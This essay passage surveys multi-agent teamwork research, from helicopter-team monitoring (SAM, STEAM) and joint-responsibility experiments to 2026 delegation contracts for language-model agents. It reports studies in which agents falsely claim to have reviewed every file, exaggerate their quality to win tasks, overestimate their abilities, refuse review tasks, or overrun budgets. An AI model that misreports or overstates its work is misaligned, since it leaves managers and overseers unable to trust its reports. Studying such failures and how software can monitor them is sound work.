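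Finally, agents can hold on to an expectation after the circumstances that justified it have changed. In *What is Wrong With Us?*, Kaminka and Tambe (1998) describe a team of simulated military helicopters whose scout was shot down. The agents that knew about the loss began sending messages to arrange a replacement. The others hadn't seen the crash and didn't understand the messages, so they ignored them and still expected the scout to report.

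### Detecting faults by watching teammates

Kaminka and Tambe had collected dozens of such failures over two years. In one, a scout and two attack helicopters were to fly to a landmark, where the attackers would land while the scout flew ahead. One attacker didn't detect the landmark with its sensor and kept flying with the scout, even though it could see the other attacker had landed. In another, a helicopter that hadn't received the correct mission details hovered at the base while its teammates flew away. None of the agents in either team reacted to the odd behaviour.

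A human observer would have noticed these failures at once. Kaminka and Tambe tried to give agents a similar ability with a system called SAM, for Socially Attentive Monitoring. They took the idea from the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that when people have no objective way to judge their opinions and abilities, they compare themselves with others, especially those who are similar.

SAM first uses each teammate's movements to infer what plan it is following, because asking by radio could expose the helicopters to the enemy. Each agent's activity forms a hierarchy, from executing the mission at the top, through flying the planned route, down to a particular method of flight. SAM then compares the monitoring agent's hierarchy with its teammates', level by level.

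The meaning of a difference depends on the relationship between the agents. The upper levels contain team plans, which all members should start and end together, so any difference at those levels is a failure of coordination. The individual plans below them can properly differ between roles, as when a scout flies forward while an attacker waits on the ground. At this level, SAM therefore gives weight only to differences between agents with similar roles, such as the hovering helicopter and another attacker that has left.

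SAM then looks for a belief that would explain the difference. In the landmark case, the monitoring agent is still following the flight plan while its teammates have switched to waiting. They could have ended the flight plan because they had met an enemy or reached the landmark, but they would have started waiting only if they had reached the landmark. The monitoring agent therefore adopts the belief that they have reached it, and lands. If the monitoring agent has seen the landmark and a teammate has missed it, the monitoring agent tells the teammate.

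Kaminka and Tambe tested SAM on every combination of agents missing the landmark. Only one agent ran SAM, first as an attacker and then as the scout. At least one agent failed in 14 of the 16 runs.

| Role of the agent running SAM | Runs with a failure | Detected | Diagnosed and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Scout | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 9 |

In two of the three runs where SAM detected nothing, all three agents had missed the landmark and behaved alike, so there was no difference to detect. In the third run, both attackers had missed it, and SAM was running on one of them. The scout had correctly moved on to its next task, but that task also involved flying forward, which looked the same as continuing with the old plan.

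In the two runs where SAM detected a failure but couldn't explain it, the scout running SAM had missed the landmark along with one attacker. It saw one teammate land and the other fly on, and couldn't tell which was following the team's current plan. An attacker running SAM had solved the equivalent cases. From the two sets of runs, Kaminka and Tambe conclude that monitoring by one attacker and the scout would be enough to repair every case in which at least one agent was right. They did not report a run with both monitors active, so the tests don't show whether the two might interfere with each other.

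Kaminka and Tambe also considered two simpler approaches. Agents that monitored only themselves would have detected none of the 14 failures, though partly because every failure in the test involved an agent's own sensors missing a landmark. An attacker that imitated the other attacker would have recovered from some of its own mistakes but copied the other's, and the scout would have had no one to imitate.

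These results come from variations on a single incident. SAM's repair step also assumes that an agent's perception can be incomplete but not false, so a sensor may miss the landmark but never detects one that isn't there. Without that assumption, an agent that was right could adopt a teammate's mistake.

Watching every teammate can also take a lot of work. SAM reduces this work by storing each plan shared by the whole team only once, so an agent in a three-member team tracked 34 plans during a typical mission instead of 57. Kaminka and Tambe's later paper, *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, found that a simple method could detect every teamwork failure without false alarms when team members shared the monitoring and watched only certain key agents. A more complex central monitor had to watch the whole team and gave up some correctness to avoid missing failures.

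This kind of monitoring would be harder for the flood report because each role has only one holder, so no agent can compare itself with a colleague in a similar role. The writer could still look for signs that the team had moved from drafting to checking, such as a log of the documents the checker had opened. Without such signs, the writer couldn't tell whether the checker was quietly reading or had stopped.

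## An experiment comparing explicit and implicit groups

If the checker had a duty to announce that it had stopped, the writer of the flood report wouldn't have to look for signs of it. Jennings and Mamdani (1992), in *Using Joint Responsibility to Coordinate Collaborative Problem Solving in Dynamic Environments*, tested such a duty in a simulation of agents that diagnose faults in an electricity network. They compared agents that made an explicit agreement, agents that made the agreement but could abandon it without telling the others, and agents that only passed each other useful information.

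The study grew out of failures among agents that Jennings had built for an electricity network and for the control system of a particle accelerator. The agents cooperated well until something unexpected happened. *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* reports that they then kept working on a goal that one of them knew was obsolete, dropped work without telling the agent that had requested it, and waited for results that no agent was still producing.

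### Three agents and one fault

Jennings and Mamdani based their scenario on a real application in northern Spain. It has three agents:

- The monitor receives messages from the network and works out whether they indicate a fault. If they do, it informs the other two agents and keeps watching.
- The mapper works out which part of the network has lost power.
- The diagnoser looks for the faulty equipment, first with a quick approximate method and then with a slower, more accurate one. It compares its first results with the mapper's, because the faulty equipment should lie inside the blackout.

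The diagnosis takes 68 time units, and the mapper works only for the first 15. Things can go wrong during the diagnosis that usually only one agent can detect. For example, the monitor may find that the fault was temporary. The diagnoser can't detect this itself, so unless the monitor tells it, it will keep looking for a fault that no longer exists.

### The joint responsibility rule

The agents with the strictest agreement followed a model Jennings called joint responsibility. It builds on the theory of joint intentions, in which a group shares a commitment to act together and its members have duties towards each other. In the version that Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes published in 1990, a member that privately discovers the group's goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant must try to make this known to the whole group rather than simply stop.

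Jennings extended the duty from goals to plans. Before work starts, the agents must identify who wants to solve the problem, agree that they need a common solution, and accept a code of conduct. As Jennings and Mamdani set it out, each member then follows these steps:

1. Carry out the agreed actions at the agreed times.
2. Keep checking whether the commitment still makes sense.
3. If it doesn't, suspend its own part of the joint work.
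4. Work out whether it can remedy the problem.
5. Tell the other members that its commitment has lapsed, give the reason, and propose a remedy if it has one.

The table gives the grounds on which a member may drop its commitment. The three for goals are the ones in Jennings's sample convention.

| Commitment | Ground for dropping it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The group has already achieved it | Another agent has found the faulty equipment |
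| Goal | The reason for it has gone | The alarms did not come from a real fault |
| Goal | The group can never achieve it | The diagnoser is getting too few alarm messages |
| Plan | It won't lead to the desired result | The network has changed so much that any diagnosis would be wrong |
| Plan | An agent can't carry out one of the actions | The monitor no longer receives data |
| Plan | An agent hasn't carried out an action as agreed | The mapper took on another task and is late |

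Goals and plans need separate entries because problems with them call for different responses. If the plan fails, the agents can reschedule the work or find another way to reach the same goal, but they should all stop if the goal is pointless or impossible.

### Three ways to organise the agents

In the responsible group, the diagnoser organises the work. When it learns of a fault, it asks the other two agents whether they will take part, then proposes a time for each action in turn. An agent accepts if it is free at that time. If it has less important work then, it accepts and moves that work. If the other work is more important, it offers a later time. The diagnoser then announces the final plan, and all three follow the joint responsibility rule.

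The implicit group has no organiser, no invitations and no shared plan. Each agent acts on what it observes and forms intentions only about its own work. But the designer has given each agent a list of the kinds of information the others can use, and the agent sends them such information when it has any. This resembles the flood report with role descriptions and a shared folder.

The selfish group makes the same agreement as the responsible group, by the same procedure. The two groups differ only when the joint work runs into trouble. In the selfish group, an agent that discovers the problem stops its own part without telling the others, because telling them would take effort and bring it no direct benefit.

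### How much work each group wasted

Jennings and Mamdani measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between the event that made the joint work pointless and the moment an agent stopped working on it. For example, if a fault turns out at time 10 to be temporary and the diagnoser stops at time 15, it has wasted 5 cycles. Its work before time 10 doesn't count, because that work was sensible at the time.

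Jennings and Mamdani varied the chance that the joint work would run into trouble, from none to certainty, and averaged 100 runs for each condition. The cause and timing of the trouble were random, with every possibility equally likely. The responsible group wasted the least effort, followed by the implicit group and then the selfish group. They call the responsible group's advantage significant but report no statistical test.

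Jennings tested five kinds of trouble separately in his doctoral thesis, *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (1992), which shows where the differences came from.

| What goes wrong | Responsible group | Implicit group | Selfish group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault was temporary | The monitor tells the others, and they stop | The monitor sends the new state of the network, and the others stop | The others finish their work |
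| The diagnoser has too little data | The diagnoser tells the others, and they stop | The others carry on | The others carry on |
| The network changes substantially | The monitor tells the others, and they stop | The monitor sends the change, and the others stop | The others finish their work |
| The monitor's data feed breaks | The monitor tells the others, and they stop | The others finish their work | The others finish their work |
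| An agent postpones its part | It tells the others, and they reschedule | The others wait for it | No result reported |

The implicit group did as well as the responsible one when the bad news was about the electricity network, because its agents already exchanged such information. When the bad news was about an agent's own work, they sent nothing, and the group did as badly as the selfish one. The folder in the flood report has the same weakness. A searcher that finds a corrected damage estimate can put it in the folder, where the writer will see it, but if the searcher's archive goes offline, it has no document to put there.

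Jennings tested postponement by giving the agents extra tasks during the diagnosis and making their parts depend on each other more closely than in the other tests. An agent in the responsible group that learned of a delay could do other work in the meantime, while one in the implicit group waited idly, unaware that the result would be late. The implicit group finished later and spent more effort, though Jennings expected a smaller difference in the original scenario.

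### Credit for the duty to inform

Explicit agreement alone does not explain the responsible group's success. The selfish agents had also agreed on a goal, a plan and a timetable, yet they did worse than agents that had agreed on nothing. The responsible and selfish groups reached agreement by the same procedure, so the difference in their results must come from what agents did after discovering a problem.

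An agreement without a duty to inform can leave agents worse off than no agreement if it replaces other ways of getting news. In this experiment, Jennings and Mamdani deliberately excluded the informal exchange of information from the selfish group, on the grounds that working out who needs what takes effort. The selfish group's last place therefore shows that agents do worse when they don't share information, but it is little evidence of how an explicit agreement would perform if agents still exchanged information informally.

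The experiment also lacked a group with a duty to inform but no prior agreement, so it can't show how much the agreement contributed to the responsible group's success. The agreement may have helped because it listed the participants and their tasks, and an agent with bad news has to know who needs it. A designer could supply such a list in advance for three agents with fixed roles, but less easily for a system whose participants keep changing.

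The size of the gaps between the groups depends partly on how often each cause of trouble occurred. Jennings and Mamdani made all the causes equally likely, and the implicit group came second overall because it matched the best group in some cases and the worst in others. In a network where most trouble showed up in the shared data, it might have done almost as well as the responsible group.

The other feature is a timeout that Jennings added to the monitor in the implicit group. When the diagnoser stopped for lack of data, the monitor would have kept watching forever, waiting for a diagnosis, so Jennings made it stop after 80 time units. A shorter timeout would have reduced the waste in that case without any agreement or message between the agents, though it might also have stopped the monitor during a slow but successful diagnosis.

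### The cost of agreeing first

The responsible group took longer to start the diagnosis. With a message delay of one time unit, its agents began at time 19, whereas the implicit group's monitor began at time 7. With a delay of 15 units, the responsible group began at time 131. The implicit group's monitor still began at time 7, and its other two agents followed one message delay later.

Each extra unit of message delay therefore put off the responsible group's start by 8 units. The protocol accounts for this figure, because it needs eight messages in succession:

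- one to report the fault to the diagnoser
- an invitation and a reply
- a proposal and a reply for the mapper's action
- a proposal and a reply for the monitor's action
- an announcement of the final plan

At the longest delay, the responsible group started 124 units after the implicit group's monitor, although the diagnosis itself takes only 68. The responsible group wasted less effort, but this main result leaves out the group's main disadvantage, the late start, because wasted effort is counted only from when something goes wrong.

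Slow messages also made the duty to inform less effective, since an agent that relies on others for bad news keeps working until the message arrives. Processing power mattered less, because the responsible group needed hardly any more of it than the implicit one unless each agent could apply fewer than five of its coordination rules per cycle. This surprised Jennings, who had expected the agreement to require much more computation.

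Jennings attributed the slow start to his protocol, not to joint responsibility itself. The agents negotiated every diagnosis from scratch, even when they had dealt with the same kind of fault before. In the implicit group, the designer had settled most of these matters in advance. Reusing earlier agreements could save time, but Jennings thought the explicit group would probably never start as quickly as the implicit one. He concluded that the overhead might be too great where joint work rarely goes wrong.

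### STEAM: deciding when a message is worth sending

Milind Tambe tried to keep the duty to inform while having agents send far fewer messages. His early teams of simulated helicopters had failed in much the same ways as Jennings's agents. In one case, a commander finished fighting and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

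*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes a remedy called STEAM. STEAM agents distinguish their own plans from team plans. Before a team plan starts, the leader announces it and each member confirms. An agent that discovers that the plan is complete, impossible or irrelevant must tell the team before the plan can end. A large plan can contain smaller ones for the whole team or for parts of it, so an agent may have to inform only its own subteam. Tambe considered Jennings's model limited to two levels, a joint goal and a joint plan.

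If agents announced the start and end of every team plan, they would send a great many messages. STEAM therefore has each agent compare the cost of a message with the likely cost of silence. Let B be the value to the team of ending the plan properly, C the cost of the message, τ the probability that the teammates don't already know the news, and M the loss if they act without knowing it. Sending the message is worth B − C, and staying silent is worth B − τM on average. The agent therefore sends the message if

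τ × M > C

If a misunderstanding would be 20 times as bad as sending a message, for example, the agent should send the message whenever there is more than a 5% chance that its teammates don't know. In clear weather, the helicopters don't announce that they have reached a point on their route, because they can probably all see it and a mistake would do little harm. They do report enemy tanks, even if their teammates have probably seen them too, because a mistake would do a lot of harm.

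Jennings and Mamdani's selfish agents also weighed whether a message was worth sending, but each considered only its own gains and losses. STEAM's agents consider gains and losses to the whole team, so an agent may send the warning even if it gains nothing itself.

The same reasoning applies to starting a plan. If γ is the probability that the teammates aren't committed to the plan and E is the loss from starting without them, the leader asks for confirmation only if γ × E > C. An agent estimates γ to be low when the same team has just finished a plan and has only one possible next step. In that case, it starts without an explicit agreement and assumes that the others will do the same. STEAM thus replaces agreements with expectations where a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm. If an agent starts too early, it can stop when the others' messages arrive and make the agreement then.

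Sometimes an agent can't be sure that an event should end the plan, such as when it sees a tank that may or may not be a threat. Let δ be the probability that the plan really has to end and N the cost of a false alarm. The agent announces the end of the plan only if

δ × τ × M > C + (1 − δ) × N

When false alarms are expensive, it can warn of a possible threat instead, which leaves the plan in force.

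STEAM also partly handles agents that crash before they can inform anyone, by letting designers specify how a team plan depends on its members. If a plan needs both a scout and a waiting company, losing the only scout makes the plan impossible. Teammates that recognise the loss can then look for a replacement whose existing duties aren't critical. If nobody can replace the scout, the company returns to base instead of waiting for its report.

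### What selective communication achieved

Tambe compared three versions of a team with four helicopters. "Balanced" agents followed the rule above. "Cautious" agents sent every message, and "reckless" agents sent one only when the loss from a misunderstanding would be high. He tested all three under six sets of conditions that differed in visibility, radio channels, the penalty for sending messages, and mission demands.

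The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because an agent withheld a message of medium importance that its teammates probably needed. When Tambe opened some private radio channels to the whole team, the reckless team reached the battle position, but some of its members were then stranded there.

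Tambe ran each team on a single computer, and the extra messages kept the cautious team from keeping up with real time once it had more than six agents. In a second simulation, with transport helicopters and their escorts, the limit was seven agents.

The balanced team still sometimes sent more messages than it needed. In one transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two. But when Tambe changed the mission so that the transports arrived late, the reckless team behaved inappropriately, while the balanced team behaved as it should. Messages that seem unnecessary when all goes well can therefore protect a team when something goes wrong, much as the duty to inform did in Jennings and Mamdani's experiment.

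STEAM's savings depend on good estimates. The agents used only low, medium and high values for probabilities and costs, and designers supplied the costs. To estimate τ, an agent assumed that teammates in the same place had the same sensors and could see whatever it saw. Kaminka and Tambe describe a case that shows how this assumption can fail, in which one attack helicopter missed a landmark that its teammates had detected.

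All three of Tambe's teams used the same model of teamwork and differed only in how readily they sent messages, so he did not compare STEAM with Jennings's protocol or with an implicit group. His results show that a team can omit most of its announcements and still complete its mission, but they don't measure how much effort the remaining announcements save. Tambe also gave evidence that such rules can work in more than one setting. He reused all 283 of STEAM's rules for the transport helicopters without writing any new coordination rules, and 110 of them for a team of simulated footballers.

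### From diagnosing faults to language models

Jennings and Mamdani's experiment comes closest to directly comparing explicit agreements with role expectations, but it used only three agents on one task. The agents were honest and kept running, and the network delivered their messages. Whenever the joint work became pointless, one of the agents eventually recognised it. No agent passed on a wrong result that it believed was right, the way the searcher passed on the newspaper estimates.

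Wasted effort is also an incomplete measure of success. A group that gives up at the first sign of trouble wastes very little, even if it could have finished the job. The measure suited most of the tests because stopping was the right response in them. It would be a poor measure where agents have to decide whether a problem is serious enough to stop for.

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that kept language-model agents the same and varied only whether they explicitly accepted tasks or announced withdrawals. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports a broader test, which removed communication, memory and reasoning one at a time from agents running on Gemini and Gemma models. Removing communication hurt coordination most, whichever model the agents used. But the agents used messages to propose joint targets and assign actions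 to each other, among other things, so removing all messages can't show whether the loss of acceptance, notification or something else caused the decline.

*GenCoord* (2026) deals with commitments more directly. Its agents each have private information and commit to sequences of skills in a compact form, which reduces how much they need to communicate. The evaluation checks both whether the agents fulfilled their commitments and whether they completed the original task. Jennings and Mamdani's measure could not distinguish between these two outcomes.

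Anyone repeating the 1992 simulation with language-model agents would also have to check whether the agents obeyed the duty to inform. In the simulation, the duty was a programmed rule, so a responsible agent that recognised a problem always reported it. A language-model agent would more likely receive the duty as an instruction in its prompt, and it might stop work without reporting the problem. The responsible group would then behave like the selfish one, even though its agents had accepted both the task and the duty.

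## Delegation contracts for language-model agents

If a language-model agent can ignore a duty in its prompt, a manager has reason to keep contract terms where other software can check them. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to do this. Their effectiveness depends partly on how language models behave as contractors.

### A contractor that seldom refuses

A node in Smith's sensing network either had the right sensor or didn't, but a language model's skills are harder to state, and it may use the same skill well one time and badly the next. *COALESCE* (2025), a paper on outsourcing tasks among language-model agents, points out that this complicates comparing bids and fulfilling contracts.

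A language-model agent may also accept work that it should turn down. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind argue that such agents may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request because they are biased towards pleasing users and following instructions. The researchers borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without much thought. They say that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current models, so a model complies with any request that doesn't break a firm rule.

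In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, for example, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three reviews that concerned security or other risks. It accepted the other two, but in 40 attempts it never opened all the files.

To decline work for the right reason, an agent has to know what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for solving a Python problem and charged $1 for failing. A model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each problem, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept only the contracts it could fulfill, about half of them, and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

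Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after seeing its own failures. GPT 4.1 barely changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which problems it could solve. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the losses came from the estimates. An agent created for a single task has no history of past attempts to learn from unless its manager supplies one.

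Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chances of success repeatedly during longer programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT 4o became substantially less overconfident. A manager that asks a contractor halfway through whether it will succeed may therefore get a less accurate estimate than at the start. The newest models tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later ones may judge themselves better. On single-step problems, overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

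### A contract in seven parts

Qing Ye and Jing Tan begin *Agent Contracts* with a failure from late 2025. Two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, running up a $47,000 bill. The system had no spending limit and no rule for stopping.

Their remedy is a contract with seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

The table applies it to the searcher in the flood report.

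| Part | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The inputs | The request and the archive's address |
| O | The form and minimum quality of the output | A list of estimates with page numbers |
| S | The skills and tools the agent may use | Archive search, but no payments |
| R | Limits on resources | 30,000 tokens and 50 searches |
| T | The start time and duration | One hour from nine o'clock |
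| Φ | The success criteria | Every estimate comes from an official source |
| Ψ | Events that end the contract | The archive fails, or the council cancels |

Tokens are the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes text, and providers usually charge by the token.

Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a threshold, θ. An agent can therefore fulfil the contract despite a serious fault. Suppose page numbers count for 0.3, covering every year since 2015 for 0.3, and official sources for 0.4, with a threshold of 0.6. A complete list of newspaper estimates with page numbers scores 0.6 and fulfils the contract, even though it uses no official sources. A threshold of 1 would prevent this, but the agent would then fail if a single page number were missing.

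A contract begins as a draft. Once it becomes active, the system reserves the resources and starts monitoring the agent. The contract then ends in one of four states:

- fulfilled, if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits
- violated, if it uses up a resource first
- expired, if it runs out of time
- terminated, if someone cancels the contract

A contract becomes active when someone activates it and the resources are available, and the contractor never has to accept it. The framework also has no separate state for a contractor that wants to withdraw. In these respects, it resembles a job description with a budget more than an agreement between two agents.

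### Dividing the budget

A manager can issue subcontracts, but their budgets can't add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan suggest dividing the budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each part, or according to what the contractors request, with a cap on requests. The manager keeps 10 to 15% in reserve. In a proportional division, the share of contractor j is

bⱼ = (ωⱼ / Σω) × (B − reserve)

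where B is the total budget and ωⱼ is the estimated difficulty of that contractor's part.

Suppose the flood report has a budget of 100,000 tokens with 10,000 in reserve, and the searcher, writer and checker have difficulties of 3, 4 and 2. They get 30,000, 40,000 and 20,000 tokens. If the searcher finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 go into a shared pool with the reserve, which leaves 22,000 for any agent that runs short.

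The manager doesn't have to divide time this way, because contractors working in parallel can all use the same hour. But it still has to make sure that no subcontract outlasts the manager's own contract, which the main agent in the seqtk run failed to do.

### The four experiments

In the largest experiment, one agent wrote Python programs and another ran them against tests and either approved them or asked for changes. The agents attempted each of 70 problems once with a contract and once without. The contract limited them to 50,000 tokens, three rounds and six model calls per problem, and they received updates on their usage. Without it, they had no token limit and could take up to six rounds.

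| Average per problem | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90%, and the variance in token use was 525 times lower. The token limit can't have contributed much to this, since few if any agents can have reached it. They used only 7% of it on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens. The saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, the updates, or both, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Limits on rounds don't require a new kind of contract, since all eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan surveyed already offer them.

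The agents solved five fewer problems with the contract than without it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

In another experiment, three agents (a researcher, an analyser and a reporter) worked through 50 topics with a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. Their separate budgets never added up to more than the total, because the software enforced this limit when it allocated them. In one trial, it stopped an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens only after the agent had used 56,000. The quality of the work varied much less with contracts, mainly because one run without them was disastrous. Leaving out that run reduces the ratio of the variances from 26.7 to 1.4.

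A smaller test used 24 urgent tasks in crisis communication. A quality threshold and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23%, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything.

The remaining experiment gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three kinds of contract.

| Contract | Time limit | Average reasoning tokens | Correct | Timed out |
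|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 seconds | 0 | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | 60 seconds | 718 | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | 90 seconds | 1,519 | 86% | 10% |

Under the balanced contract, the model's success rate was 16 percentage points higher than under the urgent one, and its timeout rate was 16 points lower. If a timeout counts as a wrong answer, the model correctly solved about 95% of the puzzles it finished under either contract. Ye and Tan conclude that the model gives better answers when it can use more resources, but the longer time limit may explain the improvement better than the extra reasoning does.

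### What software can enforce

Ye and Tan enforce limits in two ways. They include the remaining budget in the agent's prompt, though the agent may ignore it. After each action, a separate monitor totals what the agent has used and stops it if it has reached a limit, whether or not the agent tries to stay within budget. The monitor can't interrupt a model call that exceeds a limit, because the provider reports the token count only when the call ends.

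| Term | Can software check it? |
|---|---|
| Total tokens, calls and rounds | Yes, by counting after each action |
| Time | Yes, by checking the clock before each action |
| Cost | Approximately, from running totals |
| Whether the agent did the steps it reports | Often, if the manager has a log of its actions |
| Quality | Only if there is a test, such as running a program |
| Whether the result serves the principal's purpose | No, this takes judgement |

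A number in a contract can make quality look easier to check than it is. Ye and Tan give the example of a code-reviewing agent that must correctly identify 80% of the issues in a program. To enforce this, someone must already know how many issues the program contains.

Smyth and colleagues show why a manager might want the log as well as the contractor's report. They asked agents to review sets of files and counted a file as opened if the agent received even one line unique to that file. By this lenient test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

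Requiring the agents to hand parts of the review to contractors increased the number of files opened. But when a review was incomplete, the final report was still misleading in a large majority of cases.

In this study, software counted the files, but another language model judged whether each report was misleading. A manager could avoid the need for that judgement by writing "open every file" into the contract and checking the log. The log would show that the contractor had seen at least part of every file, but not that it had understood any of them.

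### Choosing contractors by their own claims

Dellarocas and Klein warned that agents could win contracts by exaggerating their abilities, but they didn't test how much harm this could do. Prakash (2026) measured it in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*. He simulated ten contractors whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest reported scores in the group.

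Prakash compared three ways of assigning tasks: at random, to the contractor with the highest self-reported quality, and to the one with the highest verified quality. He then repeated the comparison with real models, using Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku that he limited to one or two sentences per answer and gave the highest self-reported score.

| How the manager chose | Simulation, 100 tasks per method (score out of 1) | Real models, 10 tasks (score out of 10) |
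|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest self-reported quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

Trusting the contractors' own scores was worse than choosing at random, because an exaggerating contractor won every task. Prakash calls this the provenance paradox. When he varied the size of the group, the share of exaggerators and how much they exaggerated, self-reported scores did worse than chance in only 10 of 36 settings, mostly those where at least 30% of the contractors exaggerated by a lot.

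Verification helped only in the simulation, where "verified" meant that the manager knew each contractor's true quality. Prakash reports an effect size of 9.51 standard deviations over random choice, but his averages and spreads imply about 2.2. The 9.51 figure better fits the comparison with self-reported scores. With real models, verified scores did no better than chance, though that test had only ten tasks, and Sonnet marked all the answers, including its own.

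Self-reported scores can mislead even when contractors report them honestly. If every model overestimated itself by the same amount, the best would still have the highest score. But in Barkan and colleagues' tests, the less capable Claude models overestimated themselves more, which makes weak contractors look closer in ability to strong ones than they are.

Prakash proposes labelling each score to show whether the contractor reported it, the system measured it on earlier tasks, or an outside organisation tested it. Managers could then ignore scores that contractors gave themselves. His design doesn't yet include an organisation to issue the tested scores, and such scores go out of date when a developer changes the model.

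### The price of attaching a contract

Prakash also designed a contract that a manager can attach to a task. It specifies the objective, the success criteria, a token and cost budget, a deadline, any safety constraints, and how many times contractors may pass the work on. If the result breaks the terms, the manager's software either rejects it but keeps a copy ("fail closed") or accepts it and logs the violation ("fail open"), depending on the contract.

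For example, a manager asks for a summary and allows 6,000 tokens, but the contractor uses 8,200. Under "fail closed", the manager receives a contract-violation error along with the summary, which it may still use.

Prakash's error messages also include the kind of failure, so the manager can try again if the connection failed or look for another contractor if the first lacks the ability. This addresses part of the diagnosis problem that Klein and Dellarocas left open, though a crashed contractor still sends no error message.

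The contract increases the size of a message from 972 to 1,497 bytes. Checking a result takes 0.45 microseconds, while a model takes half a second to five seconds to respond. But the check covers only the budget and the deadline. The success criteria are ordinary text, such as "include revenue figures", and the software doesn't check them. Prakash's figures therefore leave out what is probably the slowest part of checking a contract.

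Enforcement also depends on the contractor reporting its token use accurately, since the manager checks the budget after the work is done. The limit on further delegation isn't enforced while the agents are running. A contractor whose software doesn't recognise contracts does the task as if there were none.

### Authority and accountability along a chain

In a chain of contractors, a small misunderstanding can grow at every step. Suppose the council asks the writer for the cost of flooding, the writer asks the searcher for damage estimates, and the searcher asks another agent for insured losses. Each agent carries out its request because it sounds reasonable, and the council gets a figure that leaves out every uninsured home. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to interrupt such chains by questioning a request that is permissible but ambiguous, or by asking a person to confirm it.

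They also propose settling a contractor's authority before work starts. Some contractors would follow a narrow specification exactly, while others could split the task and choose their own subgoals. The contract would state which tools and data the contractor may use, how often it must report, and what certificates it needs to get the job. It would also entitle the contractor to compensation if the manager cancels and to renegotiation if circumstances change.

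Accountability is harder to arrange. In human organisations, authority usually comes with responsibility, but in a long chain of agents it can be unclear who is responsible for a bad result. Tomašev and colleagues propose records that let someone trace each success or failure to its source and tell incompetence from malice. Ye and Tan, whose agents are usually discarded after a task, instead hold the manager accountable for how it divided the work. Prakash's design records every contractor that handled a result and whether an agent, a tool or a person verified it.

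Tomašev and colleagues suggest "contract-first decomposition", in which a manager hands out a subtask only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the manager splits the subtask again until each part suits a verification method such as an automated test or a formal proof.

The framework is an untested proposal, but other researchers have tested parts of similar ideas. Ye and Tan tested budgets and a limit on web searches. Prakash simulated choosing contractors by verified ability, but assumed perfect verification. PANDA, described earlier, replaced contractors that stopped responding. The more ambitious proposals, such as contract-first decomposition, compensation for contractors and agents that question ambiguous requests, appear to have had no comparable tests.

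### What the Agent2Agent protocol records

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different developers give each other tasks. Google published it in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final in March 2026, that more than 150 organisations support the standard, and that it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

An A2A task has an identifier, an optional identifier for the conversation it belongs to, a status, outputs, a message history and metadata. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists nine possible statuses: submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled, rejected, waiting for input, waiting for authorisation and a placeholder for an unknown state.

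The "rejected" status lets a contractor refuse a task, which it couldn't do under Smith's ordinary awards. A contractor can use it at the start or later, if it finds that it "can't or won't proceed". The status doesn't show whether the contractor is unable or unwilling, although the contractor can explain in a message. None of the statuses means that the contractor has accepted the terms, and "submitted" means only that it has acknowledged the task.

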